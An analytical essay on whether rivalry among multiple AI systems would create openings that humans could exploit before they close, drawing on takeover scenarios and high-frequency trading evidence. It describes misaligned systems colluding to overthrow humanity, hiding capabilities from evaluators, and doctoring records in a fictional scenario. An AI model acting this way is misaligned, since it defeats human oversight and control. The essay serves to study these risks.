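# Human Decision Speed and the Pace of Rivalry Among AI Systems

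## The question and the argument

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI systems could come to hold more power than the people who built them. They worry most about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers and users did not intend and would reject. Many discussions assume that a single system outgrows every competitor and then arranges the world to suit its goals. Other writers consider several powerful systems built by rival companies or states, some of them misaligned and none strong enough to control the rest.

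AI systems that had taken influence from people might come into conflict, change allies and suffer setbacks. People might then win some of that influence back, much as a small country sometimes gains from a dispute between its large neighbours. But a dispute between machines could end before a government had met to discuss it. The question is largely whether such chances would last long enough for human institutions to notice them and act.

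### One dominant system or several

Writers on the subject borrow terms from the study of international relations. A *unipolar* world has one dominant AI system, while a *multipolar* world has several AI systems or groups that hold power, none of which controls the rest. In a draft paper on which of these worlds to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a multipolar world would probably be safer for people.

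They suppose that each new AI system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system dominates, there is a ninety percent chance that it doesn't share those values and humanity loses. If there are many systems, about a tenth will be friendly, and those could act as humanity's advocates among the rest. People might also keep some influence among mostly unfriendly systems, as small states do by joining coalitions.

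The arithmetic assumes that the draws are independent. Laboratories that train their systems in similar ways may repeat the same mistake, and then a hundred systems amount to little more than one draw. The point about coalitions still holds even if no system is friendly, because it requires only that systems want something from people.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) goes further than most in the same direction. In every final scenario it considers, competition is better for humanity than dominance by one system, though people could still end up miserable. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* compares the dangers of one dominant system with those of several. One dominant system could permanently lock in a single set of values, and its failure would have effects everywhere. With several systems, there would be a constant risk that one attempts a takeover,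 and they could fall into traps where each party's self-interest leaves all of them worse off. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems, and that someone who thinks such wars likely might reasonably prefer one dominant system.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), called the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma", because nobody can predict with confidence how multiple superintelligent systems would interact. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), pointed out that many systems can shut people out of power as completely as a single system can.

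Speed also bears on whether there would be several systems in the first place. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI system that wants to disable its nearest rival before the rival can protect itself. The leader succeeds, and the world becomes unipolar, if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the rival trails the leader. If the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3, the chance that one system ends up alone is about 0.3 percent. Cut the attack to 6 units and stretch the lag to 60, and that outcome is nearly certain. The model leaves out people as players, but it does imply something about their situation. A multipolar world persists only where defences are ready before attacks are, and a contest of that kind could run for years. How long any particular chance for people would last within it is a separate matter.

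### Openings and the time people need

An *opening* is a period in which rivalry among AI systems lets people gain something they could not gain before or after it. Suppose two AI systems that each run half of a country's freight network come into conflict, and one offers to give the transport ministry back its old controls in return for help against the other. The ministry has an opening for as long as the offer stands. The *lifetime* of an opening is the time from when it first exists until nobody can use it any longer. *Tempo* is how quickly the moves and countermoves of a contest follow one another. *Response time* is how long people need to notice an opening, decide what to do and carry it out.

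People can use an opening only if

noticing + deciding + acting < lifetime.

The time limit starts when the opening appears, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose the offer to the ministry lasts ten days. Officials learn of it after four days, take five more to agree on an answer and need another three to get engineers into the control rooms. The engineers arrive two days late, although each stage was quick by government standards.

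Much the same three stages appear in work on control in general. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this depends partly on a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each function can fail in its own way, as when indicators lag behind events, decision-makers freeze, or the intervention comes at the wrong moment. They list too little reaction time among the ways control can be lost. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which deals with the oversight of AI laboratories, also makes time a condition of meaningful human control, requiring that people be able to step in "while intervention can still change the outcome".

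However long an opening lasts, people can't use it unless they notice it, and AI systems need not conduct their disputes and alliances in public. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a group of forecasters, an American and a Chinese system secretly join forces in early October, and the US government still does not know a month later.

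A high tempo does not by itself make openings short. Two armies can exchange fire every minute across a front that does not move for years. Openings are short when the fast moves are also the ones that close them. In the freight example, the rival system could end the ministry's chance within seconds by making its opponent a better offer. If the rival had to build a new port first, the ministry would have much longer, because construction is a physical step that faster thinking cannot shorten much.

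### Four premises

The case against expecting much from rivalry runs as follows.

1. Rivalry among AI systems creates openings that people could use.
2. Those openings close at the tempo of the AI systems.
3. Human institutions respond more slowly than that.
4. People cannot close the gap without giving up the judgment that made their action worth having.

If all four hold, rivalry gives people little chance of recovery.

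Premise 1 is a concession to optimists. Anyone who rejects it, perhaps because rival AI systems might settle among themselves, reaches the same pessimistic conclusion in fewer steps. The evidence on it is reasoning about what rival AI systems would want from people, and cases in which a weaker party benefited from a conflict among stronger ones.

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis describes the most deliberate form of this hope, in which people try to keep some control by putting misaligned systems in situations where each gains by betraying another, for instance by making one supervise the other. He rejects the idea, partly because of a version of premise 2. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonizing powers off against each other. The tribe is clever enough, but it can act less often than they can. It makes one power a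 sensible offer, but before the tribe's next scheduled meeting with that power, the two powers have met many times and each has worked out what the tribe is up to, so the offer has lost much of its value.

Premise 2 depends mainly on whether real openings would decay like the tribe's offer. The evidence that they would comes from fields where machines already compete at speed, such as financial markets and cyber attack. It must be weighed against the industrial steps that may hold machines back and the record of how long splits between rival states have lasted.

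The evidence for premise 3 is how long governments and companies have taken to notice trouble, decide and act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect them to struggle with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). These agents are hard to oversee effectively when they work at superhuman speed and scale, and harder when they interact with one another. Emergency shut-off switches might also fail. The paper discusses agents that people have chosen to deploy, and hostile systems would presumably be harder to oversee.

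Premise 4 is probably the most open to dispute. People could approve a response in advance, to take effect when a stated condition is met. This would be fast because nobody weighs the facts at the time. They could also rely on an AI adviser, which would be fast because a machine weighs the facts. Either way, the people nominally in charge may add little. Slowing the contest itself would leave their judgment intact, so premise 4 is true only if that option fails too. The evidence comes from nuclear command, where leaders may have minutes to decide, from existing arrangements that fix a response beforehand, from past attempts to slow a contest down, and from research on people who supervise automated systems.

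*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than their human reviewers can examine. Reviewers start to accept the agents' output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to review properly. All of this can happen well before any visible failure. This matters for premise 4 because it suggests that people can give up their judgment without deciding to.

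The conclusion also depends on how many openings there are. If rivalry produced fifty, and people had an independent two percent chance of using each one, they would use at least one about 64 percent of the time. The chances would not really be independent, since an institution too slow for one opening is too slow for the next of the same length, but lengths will vary. The argument therefore has to cover the longest openings as well as the typical ones, at least where people could gain something that would permanently change their position.

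### How fast AI systems work now

A recent software project shows how fast AI can work. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published by Bun's creator on 8 July (Sumner, 2026), puts the original at 535,496 lines without comments. With one engineer supervising, the agents took eleven days to produce a version that passed all of Bun's existing tests. The first full draft took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, worked at once and together wrote around 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year to do the job by hand.

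Jarred Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the figures are his own, including the estimate of human labour. In July, the programmer Simon Willison inspected the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Willison (2026) concluded that the translated program was in everyday use on millions of devices. His check supports the claim that the program is in use, but doesn't verify the hours or the comparison with human engineers.

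Sumner estimates that the agents were about 33 times faster than a human team in calendar time. The task suited them unusually well because they had a finished original to copy, a test suite with more than a million checks to catch their errors, and no opponent. A struggle for power would offer none of these advantages, so today's systems would probably have a smaller speed advantage in one.

The supervision is as relevant to premises 3 and 4 as the speed is to premise 2. The change added more than a million lines. Sumner read a good deal of the code himself, but he relied heavily on separate copies of Claude used only to find faults, and he checked that they were catching real ones. Nineteen known faults still got through, and his team has since fixed them all. He adopted the new version on 14 May but did not yet feel confident enough to release it. Claude Code first shipped with it on 17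 June, so the wait for release was about three times as long as the translation.

No contest among independent AI powers exists today. The companies that build AI compete hard, but people own and run them, and the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents overstepped their limits were not struggles between AI powers. All the evidence on the four premises is therefore analogy or projection, and the analogies come from contests among people or among machines that people own and can switch off.

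The AI Futures Project scenario is a detailed and carefully invented projection. In it, the American government orders two rival systems to examine each other, and within a week they devise and run hundreds of tests that human researchers would need months to formulate. One system is misaligned and has doctored its records. The scientists cannot settle the question, and the President orders a shutdown because the system is more likely than not to be misaligned. By then a stolen copy has been at work in China for weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who belongs to the project, wrote that the pattern of events felt "a bit too fast" to him, but that he took it seriously because such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

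## When an opening is of use to people

Premise 1 is that rivalry among AI systems creates openings that people could use. But rivals could quarrel, regroup and damage each other for years without changing people's position. What people could gain from such an event depends partly on the kind of event and partly on what they know and control when it happens.

### Alliances, conflicts and weakened leaders

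In a change of alliance, a system leaves one partner and looks for another, or two rivals bid for the support of a third party. People could ask for something in exchange for their support, such as the return of a function they used to run. They would most likely learn of the change only when one of the systems approached them, at a time of its choosing. If it had tried other partners first, much of the opening would already have passed.

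In an open conflict, systems destroy or seize each other's resources. They suddenly need electricity, spare parts and repair crews, and whoever controls these can demand more in return. Open conflict is the easiest event to notice because services fail and data centres go dark, though people may not know which system did what. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Much of this conflict would do no visible damage. The paper also warns that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one of two misaligned systems confronts people first, to get ahead of the other.

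A leader is weakened when the strongest system loses ground, perhaps after a failed upgrade or a fire at a data centre. This may be the most valuable event of all, because people could act without anyone's consent. They could revoke the system's access or reinstall their own software. It is also the hardest to recognize. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI system that people would halt if they knew how capable it was. Provided highly capable systems are not too common, each of them hides its ability whenever

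cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V,

where η is the chance that an evaluation exposes the deception and V is what the system gains by continuing. If V is 100 and η is 0.3, hiding pays at any cost below 70. Even systems that share human goals would hide, so long as they value continuing. A leader that looks weak may therefore be a strong one that wants people to leave it alone. A leader that really is weak has the opposite motive where its rivals are concerned, and would try to look strong.

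### What people need besides the event

People can use an opening if it exists, they can see it, they have something that matters to a contestant, and what they gain lasts after the opening closes. The length of an opening does not determine whether it meets the last two conditions.

What people hold may be something a contestant needs or a way to hurt it. Mohseni's model includes both. A system that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

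dependence + cost people can impose > share people need.

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the system would lose without people. The cost is the further output people could destroy if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same total. The share is the fraction of all resources that people need to live as well as before. Suppose a system would lose 30 percent of its output without people, who could destroy another 5 percent and who need 40 percent of the resources. The system would give up at most 35 percent, so no bargain it would accept lets people live as well as before. That standard is demanding, and an opening that falls well short of it could still leave people better off than they were last week.

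In the model, competition among AI systems for human partners raises people's share, but never above the systems' dependence on them. If two rivals each own power stations, chip factories and robots to run them, neither needs to outbid the other for human help. People might still be able to threaten one of them, but that threat matters less and less unless it grows as fast as the system's output.

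A system's dependence on people doesn't by itself get any particular group good terms. Mohseni finds that if a system can buy what it needs from any of several interchangeable groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Ten countries with equally good ports, for example, would undercut one another. They could do better by bargaining jointly, but the opening might close before they could form a coalition.

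Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, on the assumption that superintelligent systems want what people produce. In his model several equally strong systems each dominate an area. People cannot punish any of them, but can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. A system that takes everything gets a large amount S at once and a small amount s in every later period, after people have left. If it holds back, it gets a moderate amount T every period. It holds back as long as

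δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the system values the next period compared with this one. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, any system with a δ of 0.5 or more holds back.

In Thompson's model, people leave after one period. If they need n periods, and the system can keep taking the full amount in the meantime, δⁿ replaces δ in the same algebra. With the figures above, a system whose δ is 0.9 holds back if people can leave within six periods, but not if they need seven. Slow people lose the protection of competition even when nothing blocks their exit. As Thompson acknowledges, they lose it entirely if the systems collude or one outgrows the rest.

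The last condition is that the gain outlasts the rivalry that produced it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of war, in which two sides fight when they cannot agree on their chances or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. He expects little trust because AI abilities may grow quickly and in jumps. A system that accepts terms today may be strong enough to ignore them in a year, and both sides know this. Conventions that limit human wars may not help much, since they rely on symmetries, such as both sides having cities and civilians to protect. Mohseni advises making binding arrangements while people can still halt the move to more capable and independent systems, because later terms will reflect the systems' greater bargaining power.

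A promise obtained during a dispute is thus worth little once the dispute is over, so people gain more from a physical change. In the freight example, a ministry that regains its controls only by agreement keeps them until the system no longer needs its help. If the ministry's engineers have removed the remote links, the system must regain access before it can take the controls back.

### How soon the systems might settle

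An opening created by a dispute closes when the parties settle, and writers disagree about how soon that would happen. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis describes several ways they could settle, which would take very different lengths of time.

The fastest way for AI systems to settle their rivalry takes no time. If highly intelligent systems all reason well, they reason alike, and each can predict what the others will decide. They could join forces against people without exchanging a message, and people would never see a dispute. The systems could also make a treaty by building a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs and handing it all their resources. Ruthenis grants that they couldn't build it while people were still around, but thinks the prospect of it would be enough to make them cooperate beforehand. The tribe in his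 story loses by a slower, more ordinary process. Once its scheme is common knowledge, the power it wanted to betray makes a better offer. This process takes as many rounds of bargaining as the rivals need to discover the scheme and outbid it, and could last seconds or months depending on the time between rounds.

Critics in the same thread expect something like lasting blocs. One commenter argued that misaligned systems are also misaligned with each other, and that partly friendly systems would gather around human interests while the rest formed a coalition of necessity. This commenter also objected to the history behind the tribe's story, since colonial powers fought one another far more than they cooperated. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized had ended up better off. The commenter replied that they generally hadn't, but that some peoples did much better than others and their choice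 of ally probably mattered. If this is right, disputes would last as long as the blocs did, and people would have years to pick a side.

A different commenter doubted that the systems would negotiate at all, because engineers usually build software services that keep no memory of a request after answering it. An AI system that assesses a hospital patient, loses all memory of it and moves on to checking the safety of a building has no chance to conspire. This is a reasonable point about systems that people still design and run, but it is much weaker for systems that have already taken influence from people, which could presumably keep whatever memories they chose.

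The argument resumed in July 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that includes an ending in which misaligned systems kill everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defences would improve too, since the second-strongest AI could help people protect themselves from the strongest. Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In the discussion there, Lukas Finnveden thought it likely that several misaligned superintelligences, with no friendly one among them, would be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains.

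A commenter called GideonF was not convinced, because three systems that conspire get about a third each, whereas one that uses human resources to defeat the other two might keep, say, 80 percent. On those figures, if a defeated system gets nothing, a system can expect to get more by betraying the others whenever its chance of success is above about 42 percent. Tom Davidson added that a single defector could expose the rest. He also thought people had an advantage in making deals because they can rely on legal institutions, while systems that are lying and breaking the law to seize power have little reason to trust one another.

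Finnveden didn't expect the systems to rely on promises. They would try to arrange matters so that each still had some bargaining power after the takeover, and he said that if this proved very difficult, he would think a joint takeover meaningfully less likely. So the systems have to agree on terms and then secure them. If the talks take a thousand exchanges of a tenth of a second each, they are over in less than two minutes. But if each side must then spend two weeks checking the other's data centres for hidden copies and weapons, people still have those two weeks to exploit the dispute. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that AI systems could help to resolve conflicts by searching more widely for solutions, monitoring agreements or mediating, which would shorten both steps. No one has yet observed such a settlement, so any estimate of how long it would take to secure is a guess.

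People also have to secure their deals. Ruthenis argued that people cannot verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that any checking tools it gave them would be rigged. Finnveden thought that once AI systems reached some level of ability, people could no longer tell which faction was telling the truth. He also gave less than even odds that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. If these objections are right, a slow settlement among the systems wouldn't help people make a deal that depends on trust. It could still help them take something that needs no promise, like physical control of a power station.

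### The arithmetic of recurring openings

Even if rivals settle most disputes within minutes, some may drag on, and systems that have settled may fall out again. Suppose openings arrive independently at an average rate of r a year, and that a share S(R) of them lasts longer than the response time R. (This S is unrelated to the one in Thompson's model.) Usable openings then arrive at a rate of r × S(R) a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is

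1 − exp(−r × S(R)).

If people can expect an average of one usable opening a year, the chance of getting at least one in a given year is 63 percent. The chance is 95 percent with an average of three and about 10 percent with an average of 0.1.

All the figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose r is 365, an average of one opening a day, and lifetimes follow one of two patterns. In the exponential pattern, an opening is equally likely to close in the next hour however long it has lasted, and the average lifetime is one day. In the heavy-tailed pattern, every opening lasts at least an hour and S(R) = 1 hour / R, so half last more than two hours, a quarter last more than four, and a few last for months.

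| Response time | Exponential, average one day | Heavy-tailed, minimum one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 days | 91% | 95% |
| 7 days | 28% | 89% |
| 14 days | 0.03% | 66% |
| 30 days | practically zero | 40% |

The typical opening is much shorter in the heavy-tailed pattern, where half of openings close within two hours, against nearly 17 hours in the exponential pattern. Yet people who need a week are about three times as likely to get a usable opening in the heavy-tailed pattern. They can use one opening in 168 there, against one in about 1,100 in the exponential pattern, and openings that close sooner make no difference to them. If every opening that now lasts less than a day lasted one second instead, the typical opening would shrink to a second in both patterns, but the table would not change.

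So even solid evidence that most openings would close in seconds is not enough for people who need a week. They need to know how many would last longer than that, and how often those would occur. Rare events are hard to measure, and the invented pattern is least trustworthy for the longest-lasting openings. It gives openings an infinite average lifetime, which is impossible in a real contest. If every dispute were guaranteed to end within six days, the 89 percent would become zero.

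A faster response helps most in the exponential pattern, where cutting the response time from seven days to five raises the chance from 28 to 91 percent. In the heavy-tailed pattern, the same cut adds only six percentage points. An institution that cannot respond in less than a month has no realistic chance in the exponential pattern but a fair chance in the heavy-tailed one.

The rate should count only openings that meet the other conditions. Suppose people can detect one opening in ten, hold something relevant in half of those, and would keep the gain in half of what remains. The 365 openings become about nine, and the chance with a seven-day response falls to around 5 percent in the heavy-tailed pattern and under 1 percent in the exponential one. These estimates may be too low, because long openings are presumably easier to detect than short ones. The formula also counts every usable opening,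 though people could well fail to use one.

Real rivals would break the assumptions in at least three ways. They might stage openings. A system could fake a quarrel to learn what people would do, or to get an offer it could show to its rival, and it would keep the quarrel going until people had time to respond. Staged openings would therefore collect among the long ones. Two of them a year would make up about half of all the openings that outlast a week in the heavy-tailed pattern, and six out of seven in the exponential pattern. Checking for fakes takes time, which lengthens the response. (False alarms cause similar trouble for automatic triggers.)

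Openings may also be linked. One crisis could produce ten of them, all of which close when it ends. If the 365 came in such bunches, people would have 36 or 37 separate chances a year, and the seven-day figures would drop to 20 percent and 3 percent. Several openings at once could also overwhelm the officials handling them. But people might learn from an early opening in a linked series that others were coming, and prepare for them.

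The formula's most serious omission is that the series of quarrels can end. One system might win outright, or people might lose whatever they had to bargain with, and further quarrels would then not help them. Because the formula leaves this out, it makes a usable opening practically certain over enough years in either pattern. Suppose instead that the contest is equally likely to end at any moment and lasts a year on average. The chance of an opening longer than a week before the contest ends is then about 68 percent in the heavy-tailed pattern and 25 percent in the exponential one. If the contest lasts a month on average, the chances fall to 15 percent and 3 percent.

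## How long openings last in automated markets

The lifetimes in that arithmetic were invented. Real measurements exist for financial markets, where computer programs have competed for about two decades and exchanges log their moves to a small fraction of a second. Economists and physicists have used these logs to measure how long opportunities for profit last, from the price move that creates them until somebody takes them. These opportunities involve only money, but they are still probably the most direct evidence available on premise 2, that openings close at the tempo of the machines.

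### Prices that are briefly out of date

A market maker is a firm that posts standing offers, called quotes, to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose a market maker in New York quotes prices for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, while traders in Chicago buy and sell the E-mini, a futures contract on the same index. When the E-mini jumps, the SPY quotes briefly reflect the old price. Anyone who buys SPY at the old price and sells the E-mini at the new one makes an almost certain profit. Traders call this latency arbitrage, after the delay, or latency, before one market catches up with another.

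The market maker sees the jump too and sends the exchange a message withdrawing its old quote, while other firms send messages to buy at that price. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the market maker avoids the trade only if its message arrives first. If it races nine equally fast firms, it loses nine times out of ten. The other firms don't need secret information, since everyone learns at the same moment that the quote is wrong.

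*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) measured how long traders could profit from gaps between the prices of the E-mini and SPY. It used prices from the exchanges' direct data feeds for 2005 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The two prices moved together almost perfectly over a day, an hour or even a minute. Over 10 milliseconds, the median correlation was only 0.09 in 2011, and over one millisecond it was below 0.01. The paper found about a thousand profitable trading opportunities a day and estimated their total value at around $75 million a year, or roughly $300 each.

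The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout, and the number of opportunities rose and fell mainly with market volatility. Over the same period, firms spent heavily on speed. One company dug a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, to cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links later cut it to 8.5. This spending left the opportunities about as profitable as before but raised the speed a firm needed to capture them. Light takes roughly 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so a round trip cannot take less than about 8.

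In the earlier formula, S(R) is the share of openings that outlast a given response time, and it fell sharply for firms that did not get faster. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds could respond in time to at least half of the openings in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011. If rivalry among AI systems followed the same course, people might see as many disputes as before, with as much to gain from each, but respond too late to nearly all of them.

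Ordinary price data show who got a stale quote but leave out everyone who tried and failed. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a legal request to obtain from the London Stock Exchange every message that traders sent about the 350 largest British companies during nine weeks in the autumn of 2015, including messages that arrived too late. A failed attempt to take or cancel a quote is evidence of a race. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in those shares.

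In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's and won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The stale quote existed for longer than the winning margin, since the winner first had to learn of the price change and send a message, so the margin mainly shows how evenly matched the fastest firms were.

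The average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and made 87 percent of the losing attempts, because the same few firms entered race after race. They took about 80 percent of the quotes traded in races, while other participants supplied 58 percent of those quotes. Many of those other participants presumably had computers too, but a computer was of little use in these races unless it was among the fastest.

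No human trader could have entered such a race by hand. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, cite research in which a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, the quickest that anyone can notice a cue and physically react is about one second. The median opening lasted about a tenth of a second in 2005 and less than a hundredth of a second in 2011. People trading by hand were therefore already too slow before the period of fastest spending began, and the later acceleration only decided which machines won. One second is also only enough time to notice and react, not to consult a colleague or check whether the signal is real.

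These figures cover the fast end of the range, so they don't show how long market opportunities typically last. Aquilina and colleagues define latency arbitrage as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that capturing it is mainly a contest in speed. That definition excludes an undervalued company that takes an analyst three months to understand. The median of 7 milliseconds also doesn't show how long the longest-lasting opportunities stayed open.

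### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Events in the same markets unfolded at several speeds on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their final account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, nearly five months later. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of its summary.

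Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled trading. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent, and standing offers to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it held. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the group had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

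At first, other traders absorbed the selling, including high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade in large volumes and hold positions only briefly. From 2:41 those firms were selling too. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, and by the end of 2:44 the E-mini had lost about 3 percent in four minutes. Then the high-frequency firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds.

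At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Sellers eased off, buyers came in, and after trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied and began to climb, although the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51. The regulators' staffs credited the pause with giving traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. The timing fits, but nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause. Five seconds is too short for people to meet and agree on a response, so the pause depended on a standing rule written long before.

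People made their decisions during the second crisis, which hit the shares of individual companies. At about 2:45 many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They asked whether the prices were data errors and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with one side of a deal. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

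Many of them pulled back, and a significant number left the market altogether. Those who switched to trading by hand could follow only some securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each decision was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together they left so few real offers that orders met placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the market price only to satisfy exchange rules. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. In its account of the day, CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, recorded shares of the consulting company Accenture at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had resumed trading.

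Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once staff had checked their data and systems and offers had returned. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but trades at half the normal price stood. Many traders complained that the process was not transparent, and uncertainty about which trades would stand made some less willing to trade.

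The disorder in individual shares lasted about 15 minutes, more than 100,000 times as long as the median trading opportunity that Budish and colleagues measured for 2011. So even in a market where most opportunities close in milliseconds, prices can occasionally stay badly wrong for long enough that people have time to think. One afternoon is not enough to estimate how often this happens. The people who used those minutes were already at their desks, with authority to trade and systems they understood, and an institution that needed a day to respond would have missed the episode.

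The cancelled trades complicate the rule that people must act within an opening's lifetime. The trades had taken a fraction of a second, but exchange officials could still cancel them after the market closed because the exchanges had a record of every trade and the power to annul it. This in effect extended the deadline for human action from seconds to hours. Traders who had bought Accenture at one cent lost their gains even though they had acted in time.

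### Price spikes faster than people can react

Whole markets rarely crash, but individual shares often jump or plunge. Johnson and colleagues searched prices from several American exchanges between 2006 and 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, an average of more than ten per trading day. The two they chose as examples each lasted 25 milliseconds.

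They argued that the market behaves differently on timescales too short for humans to react. The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second fitted a power law, in which moves become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. The fit broke down as they included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. They concluded that machines alone determine prices below these durations, and called this an all-machine phase. They published a later version in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

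Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, N traders each watch the last m price moves, up or down, and use whichever of their strategies has worked best recently. The number of distinct strategies is 2^(m+1), so crowding depends on

η = 2^(m+1) / N.

A program that must act within milliseconds can use little history, so m is small. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders would average more than 60 per strategy. Many of them then sell at the same moment without any agreement. In a crowded market, where η is below 1, price swings grow in proportion to N, so a hundredfold increase in traders makes the swings a hundred times larger. In an uncrowded market, where η is above 1, they grow only with the square root of N, so the same increase makes them about ten times larger.

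In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) examined 5,529 of these events in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. They doubted that machines reacting to one another caused most of them. They reasoned that a single big jump in a quoted price comes from one large order, which a person could have placed, while a rapid series of small jumps requires computer programs. They reported that in at least 60 percent of events the largest part of the price change came from a single order.

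Their detailed figures give somewhat weaker support. In 57 percent of crashes and 60 percent of spikes, one order moved the quote by at least 0.5 percent, but the average event moved the price by about 1.4 or 1.5 percent, so that order may not account for most of the change. The stronger evidence is that a single order moved the quote by at least 0.8 percent, the size threshold for an event, in 40 percent of crashes and 45 percent of spikes. Braun and colleagues' timestamps were also accurate only to the second, and they acknowledged that the question needed finer data.

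*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used millisecond timestamps for 2014 and nanosecond timestamps for 2021. Among 100 heavily traded shares, it found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines had 444 of the 2021 events on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when a rising price pushes traders who had bet on a fall to buy. The biggest jumps tended to follow periods of little trading, which suggested a brief shortage of offers. When traders withdraw their offers, gaps appear between the remaining prices, and the next order moves the price across a gap. A person or a program can do any of this. Programs handled about 92 percent of American share volume by 2019, yet the pattern in 2021 resembled earlier patterns.

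This dispute about what starts the events barely affects the problem for premise 2, because a plunge that begins with a human order still ends before a second person can respond. People have slightly more time to respond to what happens afterward. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, while in about 30 percent the price hadn't recovered a fifth of the move after dozens of trades. A person has time to act on a price that doesn't recover, but by then the price may no longer be wrong.

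### Where the comparison with AI rivalry fails

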